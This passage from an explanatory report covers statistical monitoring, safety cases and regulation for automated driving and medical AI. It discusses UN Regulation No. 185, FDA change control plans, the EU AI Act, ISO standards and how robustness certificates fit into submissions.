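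A monitor that tracks the average risk since deployment began reacts slowly to a rise in errors after a long good period. If the error rate was 5 percent for 1,000 patients and then jumps to 20 percent, the average passes 10 percent only after another 500 patients, even if every error is known. A hospital that wants a faster response has to average over a recent window, which contains fewer labels.

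If labels never arrive, any estimate of accuracy has to assume no concept shift. A model that updates itself continuously still needs labels. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, such updates can follow random fluctuations and lower accuracy unnoticed if there is no external test.

Researchers have published few detection delays measured on real patients or drives, so a hospital has little basis for choosing a monitor by its expected delay. Yoo and Bailey report in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that the US regulator was still asking in 2025 which monitoring results should trigger a reassessment of a medical device.

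## What do regulators and safety standards ask for?

Regulators leave most of these statistical choices to the manufacturer. The main rules for automated vehicles and medical AI require evidence that a product works in its intended conditions and a plan for detecting when it stops working. None requires a robustness certificate, and few set a numerical limit on errors.

### The UN rules for automated driving

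On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that both apply to systems that can perform the entire driving task within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions they are designed for. Neither covers supervised systems such as Tesla's FSD.

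Both texts require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer starts with a broad claim, such as "this robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk in Phoenix", and divides it into narrower claims, such as "the car detects pedestrians in rain at night", until evidence can support each one. The approval authority or other assessor has to judge whether the evidence supports each narrow claim and whether those claims together establish the broad one.

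Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, lists what the manufacturer must supply. The description of the operational design domain must include geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users. The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. The manufacturer also needs a regularly audited safety management system, which is a set of company procedures covering the product from development to retirement.

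The required level of safety is qualitative. The system must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", and its driving "shall not cause a collision". In minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting after release than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The few exact figures concern details. For example, one amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) sets a deceleration of 4 m/s² for certain fallback manoeuvres and requires image recording from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it.

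Whether an automated fleet counts as safe enough can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Waymo's benchmark for city driving is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. If competent and careful drivers crash half as often, a fleet with 2.6 injury crashes per million miles would have 31 percent fewer than the average driver but would still fail the UN standard, which is based on a competent and careful driver. Britain has proposed guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies this standard and could choose between several approaches. The guidance would create no new obligations, and the World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

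Sandhu and colleagues note that after release, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions and any driving outside the operational design domain, such as in fog the car was not built for. The rules also assume that the software does not learn while it drives. A proof about the network's weights therefore stays valid until the next update, although the images the car receives may change before then.

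The yearly data could eventually support numerical limits. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an October presentation by the European Commission on indicators such as the distance to the car ahead. In a US dataset of recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, that distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. Both measures clearly help identify danger, but an AUC does not establish the value at which an authority should intervene.

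### Where the UN rules apply

Regulation No. 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) notified member states of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted only if no more than one fifth of them object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the framework to enter into force in roughly a month, which is wrong for this regulation.

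The two texts belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. Regulation No. 26 is a template that each country has to turn into national law.

| Place | How the rules take effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Japan, South Korea | Approval before sale under Regulation No. 185 | Waiting for the objection period to end |
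| Canada | National standard containing all or part of Regulation No. 26 | Consultation closed in May |
| China | National regulation based on No. 26, with more detailed provisions | In preparation |
| United States | National rulemaking, if the government chooses to adopt any of it | No federal performance rule for automated driving |

The EU already approves fully automated vehicles under its own 2022 regulation. Approval authorities or their technical services assess each system against listed specifications. An amendment published on EUR-Lex keeps this arrangement and adds separate specifications for automated parking. Transport Canada asked the public whether Canadian driving conditions pose risks that the UN text does not cover. Electric Autonomy's *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives winter highways and rural stretches as examples. This is covariate shift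 between countries, since a safety case built on Californian roads contains little evidence about snow.

American law makes the UN approach hard to copy. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so federal standards must be objective enough for them to check their own compliance. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that cannot incorporate the UN text must notify the World Forum and give its reasons. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its regulations.

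NHTSA is planning a rule of its own. The Office of Management and Budget's list of planned rules describes tests of driving skills that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", and gives October 2026 as the date for a first notice. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, says a manufacturer should "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". He hopes to finish the rule before the end of the current presidential term. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and validation, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

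### Standards behind a driving safety case

Engineers usually build a safety case using voluntary standards. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but cannot see a lorry against a low sun. The low sun is a "triggering condition" in the standard's terms. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They redesign the system or restrict its use to make the known hazardous scenarios safe, then search for unknown ones through varied testing until they can argue that few remain.

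ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers a car's AI components. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for a model from the hazards of the whole car, check that the training and test data cover the intended conditions, and continue to collect evidence after release. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists many topics that a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold in use. Neither these two standards nor ISO 21448 sets a general pass mark for a perception model. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer chooses a criterion for acceptable risk and defends it.

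A footnote in the EU's 2022 regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American rate of 1.09 in 2013. A manufacturer relying on road driving alone would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its system meets the criterion.

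In a safety case, engineers can translate such a figure into a requirement for the camera model. Suppose they allot a tenth of the permitted risk, 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, to pedestrians the car fails to detect at night. Suppose also that a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 100 hours, and that one miss in ten is fatal. If m is the probability of a miss, the death rate is 0.01 × m × 0.1, so m can be at most 1 in 100,000. Testers would need about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss to support that claim. Collecting them in ordinary driving would take 30 million hours, so the engineers need staged encounters, simulation or a second sensor that detects many of the pedestrians the camera misses.

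A second sensor makes the requirement easier to meet only if the two sensors fail separately. Suppose lidar misses one pedestrian in 300 and the camera misses one in 400. If those failures are independent, both sensors will miss the same pedestrian once in 120,000 encounters. But both are more likely to fail in heavy rain, so the safety case has to include evidence on how often they fail together.

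### Medical devices in the United States

In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. On 1 October 2026 the draft was still on the agency's list of guidance documents to complete as a priority. FDA guidance is not binding even when final, but it shows manufacturers what reviewers expect.

The draft covers the device from design to use. Under it, manufacturers should describe the intended patients and clinical setting, keep test data separate from training data, and show that the test data represent the patients and equipment the device will be used with. They should also report results for relevant subgroups, with confidence intervals. This would supply the results by age and sex that, as described earlier, most published summaries lacked. The draft sets no general minimum for sensitivity or specificity,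 because an acceptable value depends on the disease and on what happens to a patient after a wrong result.

The draft says that changes in patients, disease patterns or input data can degrade a model after release. It encourages manufacturers to include a plan for monitoring performance and responding to a decline. It also lists model evasion as a cybersecurity risk. In evasion, an attacker alters an input to make the model err, as a sticker on a road sign can do to a driving model. A manufacturer could use a certified radius to help address this risk, but the draft does not call for one.

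A manufacturer that finds a decline may want to retrain the model, but significant changes to a device normally require a new submission. In 2022, Congress created an exception called the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. Under the final guidance, issued in December 2024 and republished in August 2025, the plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

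For example, a plan might allow a company to extend its X-ray classifier to a new scanner if a test shows with 95 percent confidence that the classifier's sensitivity on that scanner is at least 90 percent. If the new version failed the test, the company could not release it under the plan. The device also has to keep its intended use, so the company could not use a plan for new scanners to turn a pneumonia detector into a cancer detector.

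When a plan permits many updates, comparing each version only with the one before it can let small losses add up. For example, if each update may lower sensitivity by up to 2 points, five updates could lower it from 95 to 85 percent, with every update passing its test. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the version the FDA originally reviewed, prevents this decline. The company should also use fresh test patients for each update.

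A plan can also allow different changes at different hospitals, such as a local alert threshold. This is useful when patients differ between hospitals, but each hospital then has its own version of the model and needs enough labelled cases to test it.

### European device rules and the AI Act

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires software to have "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with" its intended use. Before most diagnostic software can be sold, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence, including a clinical evaluation. After sale, the manufacturer must collect data on the device in use and report "any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents" beyond what it expected, even if no single incident is serious. The regulation requires a statistical test for such an increase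 but lets the manufacturer choose the test in its own monitoring plan.

The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The manufacturer must declare the accuracy level in the instructions for use. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Security measures should, where appropriate, address attacks that include adversarial examples.

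Article 10 of the Act also requires the data to reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will be used. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a statistical guarantee, but the manufacturer sets the thresholds. After release, the manufacturer must monitor performance and report serious incidents. Changes that the manufacturer specified in advance and the original assessment covered do not count as substantial modifications. This option is similar to the American change control plan.

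Article 15 of the AI Act applies directly to AI software that needs a notified body's assessment as a medical device, because the Act classes such software as high-risk. The article does not apply directly to vehicles, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when writing future vehicle rules. In December 2025 the Commission proposed treating medical devices the same way as vehicles, as part of a wider revision of the device rules.

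The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by purpose, such as triaging emergency patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until these duties apply, hospitals in the EU rely mainly on the Medical Device Regulation.

### Standards for robustness itself

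Manufacturers can show compliance with the AI Act by following harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the delay was a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management, not robustness. "Appropriate" in Article 15 therefore still has no agreed technical meaning.

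The international ISO/IEC 24029 series is the closest existing match for the methods behind robustness certificates. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess a neural network. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which prove a property for every input in a defined set. These properties include stability, meaning the answer stays the same across the set, and sensitivity, meaning how much the output can vary. A certified radius is a result about stability, and a Lipschitz bound is a result about sensitivity.

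Part 2 also requires the user to define the set of inputs, so a report that followed it would have to state what changes the proof covers. The standard sets no minimum radius, so two manufacturers could both follow it while one certifies its X-ray classifier against changes of one brightness level and the other against changes of ten.

### Safety cases or measurable thresholds?

An older UN rule shows what a measurable threshold looks like. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, covers a car that cuts in while travelling v metres per second more slowly. If it gives enough visible warning, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

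v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

If the faster car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of v²/12 metres to remove a speed difference of v metres per second. Without braking, it would close that gap in v/12 seconds. The limit adds 0.35 seconds for the delay before the brakes act. For a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. An engineer can measure this on a track, and two laboratories should reach the same verdict.

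The rule can't establish how often the camera will miss the other car in heavy rain. A regulator could add rain, glare, snow and a dirty lens to the test, but developers can tune a system to any published list. Supporters of safety cases prefer to make the manufacturer argue that it has covered the conditions in which its own service operates. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir welcomes the UN texts as neutral between technologies and uses. The Netherlands would go further and regulate company processes through an AI management system, without special tests for AI or a new approval for each model update.

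The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the trade association for American carmakers, supported adoption of the UN text but objected that the human-driver standard "lacks objective measurement criteria" and that nothing defines when a company has tested enough. It argued that rules about processes do not create a minimum level of safety, since the result depends on the people who apply them. It also opposed detailed requirements for simulation, including those on the qualifications of individual staff. It wants researchers to develop measurable criteria for particular scenarios before governments set a benchmark.

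Safety advocates also want clear limits, but because an authority can enforce them. In Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight*, William Wallace of Consumer Reports argues that automated systems "should be evaluated as drivers, not merely as vehicle features". The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had already called for minimum performance standards in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*.

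The UN texts leave a good deal open, as critics say. Britain reported in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for how to assess them. But an objective threshold would not solve this on its own. A company could meet a requirement to detect 99.99 percent of pedestrians by testing on clear afternoons. To make the threshold meaningful, the regulator would also have to specify the mix of light, weather and streets, which differs between Phoenix and Oslo.

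A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting firm limits for common, well-understood manoeuvres and requiring a safety case for everything else. The UN texts allow for something like this, since authorities may run their own track tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, treats the rules as a beginning and expects operational experience to be the real test.

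Experience will settle the matter only if companies count events consistently. The alliance points out that the draft used "medical attention" and "tow away" to define reportable crashes. A passenger buying a bandage might count as medical attention. A robotaxi may need towing after a bump that breaks a sensor, even if an ordinary car could drive away from it, so a limit based on such counts could penalise a fleet for fragile sensors.

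### Where a guarantee could fit in a submission

No regime prescribes a place for robustness certificates, so a manufacturer has to use each one as evidence for a claim that the assessor already needs to judge. The table shows which claims each type of certificate could support and what the manufacturer would have to add.

| Guarantee | In a driving safety case | In a medical device submission | Further evidence needed |
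|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius or certified accuracy | Cybersecurity, and robustness of the AI component | Cybersecurity, under model evasion | Why an attacker cannot exceed the radius, and tests on the deployed chip |
| Patch certificate | Tampering with signs | Rarely relevant | Largest plausible sticker, and printed tests |
| Bound for rotation, brightness or random blur | Performance within the operational design domain | Tests of image quality and equipment | Measured range of the change in use |
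| Worst-case bound over nearby populations | Margin for uncertainty about the new area | Risk analysis for new sites | Evidence that the new population lies within the radius |
| Reweighted error rate or prediction set | Extension to a new city | Support for use at a new hospital | Overlap with the old data, and no concept shift |
| Bound from a labelled local sample | Confirmatory road tests | Clinical validation, or the test in a change control plan | Random sampling and reliable labels |
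| Perception contract | Safety of perception and control together | Rarely relevant | Evidence that the error limit holds on real images |
| Sequential monitor | Reporting after release | Performance monitoring plan | A supply of labels, and a planned response to an alarm |

A robustness result can be strong evidence for one claim and irrelevant to another. Suppose a manufacturer proves that, for 80 percent of test films, changing each pixel by up to two brightness levels cannot alter a "no tumour" label. In the cybersecurity section of a submission, this shows that someone with access to the archive could not change the label on those films with alterations that small. In the clinical section, it cannot replace a study of patients, because a stable label can still be wrong.

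The manufacturer also has to tie the evidence to a specific software version. A change control plan could require engineers to recompute certified accuracy and repeat the clinical test after each retraining, and to withhold the update if either result falls below its limit. A driving safety case could require the same for each software release. A change at the hospital or in the city can make a bound on a population obsolete even if the software stays the same, so the monitoring plan should name the changes that trigger a new calculation.

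In October 2026 Japan asked the UN working group to consider end-to-end driving systems, in which one AI model performs the whole task from camera image to driving decision. Such a model may never output a labelled pedestrian or a distance to the car ahead, and without these outputs, a certificate about detection or a perception contract can't be applied. Engineers could instead try to certify the steering and braking commands, but they would first have to define which commands are safe in each scene. Japan's proposal starts by identifying the problems, including the difficulty of reproducing a decision after a crash, and leaves any specific requirements for later.
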